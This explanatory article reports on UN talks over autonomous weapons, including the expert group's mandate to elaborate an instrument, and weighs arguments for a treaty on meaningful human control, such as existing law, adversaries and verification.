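On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This mandate combines the chair's timetable with the open legal status that the three European states had proposed. The *Banner Brief*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, reports that some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and cited a resolution from the previous month in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

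Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, including Brazil, Ireland and several African states, want safeguards that guarantee meaningful human control. Campaigners say the weapons can behave unpredictably and could spread to terrorist groups or repressive governments. The Red Cross considers existing law too general to address the specific risks. The United States, Russia and Israel say humanitarian law already governs every weapon. Opponents of binding rules also want flexibility because the technology is changing fast.

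Opponents of a new treaty are right that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Whoever sends an explosive drone to a busy gas station must meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, even if software picks the aim point. But those duties don't settle how specific a person's choice of target must be. An army that approves each target and one that releases drones over a whole district can both claim to follow the law. A treaty could settle this question, but applying the existing rules more carefully would not.

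The argument about adversaries has more force, since a treaty binds only the states that join it, and Russia appears to have used such a weapon already. It is strongest for air defence, where people can die while a system waits for approval. It is much weaker for weapons that seek out and attack people, because an army doesn't need to copy an enemy's weapon to defend against it. The Red Cross's proposals would still allow supervised guns and interceptors that attack missiles and drones.

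Any treaty would be difficult to enforce. An inspector can count missiles, but he can't tell by looking at a drone whether it will attack without human permission, and a software update could change that overnight. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to examine wreckage and read unencrypted code to reach a conclusion that others still question. A treaty could require armies to record who selected each target and when, but armies would keep those records themselves and might refuse to share them.
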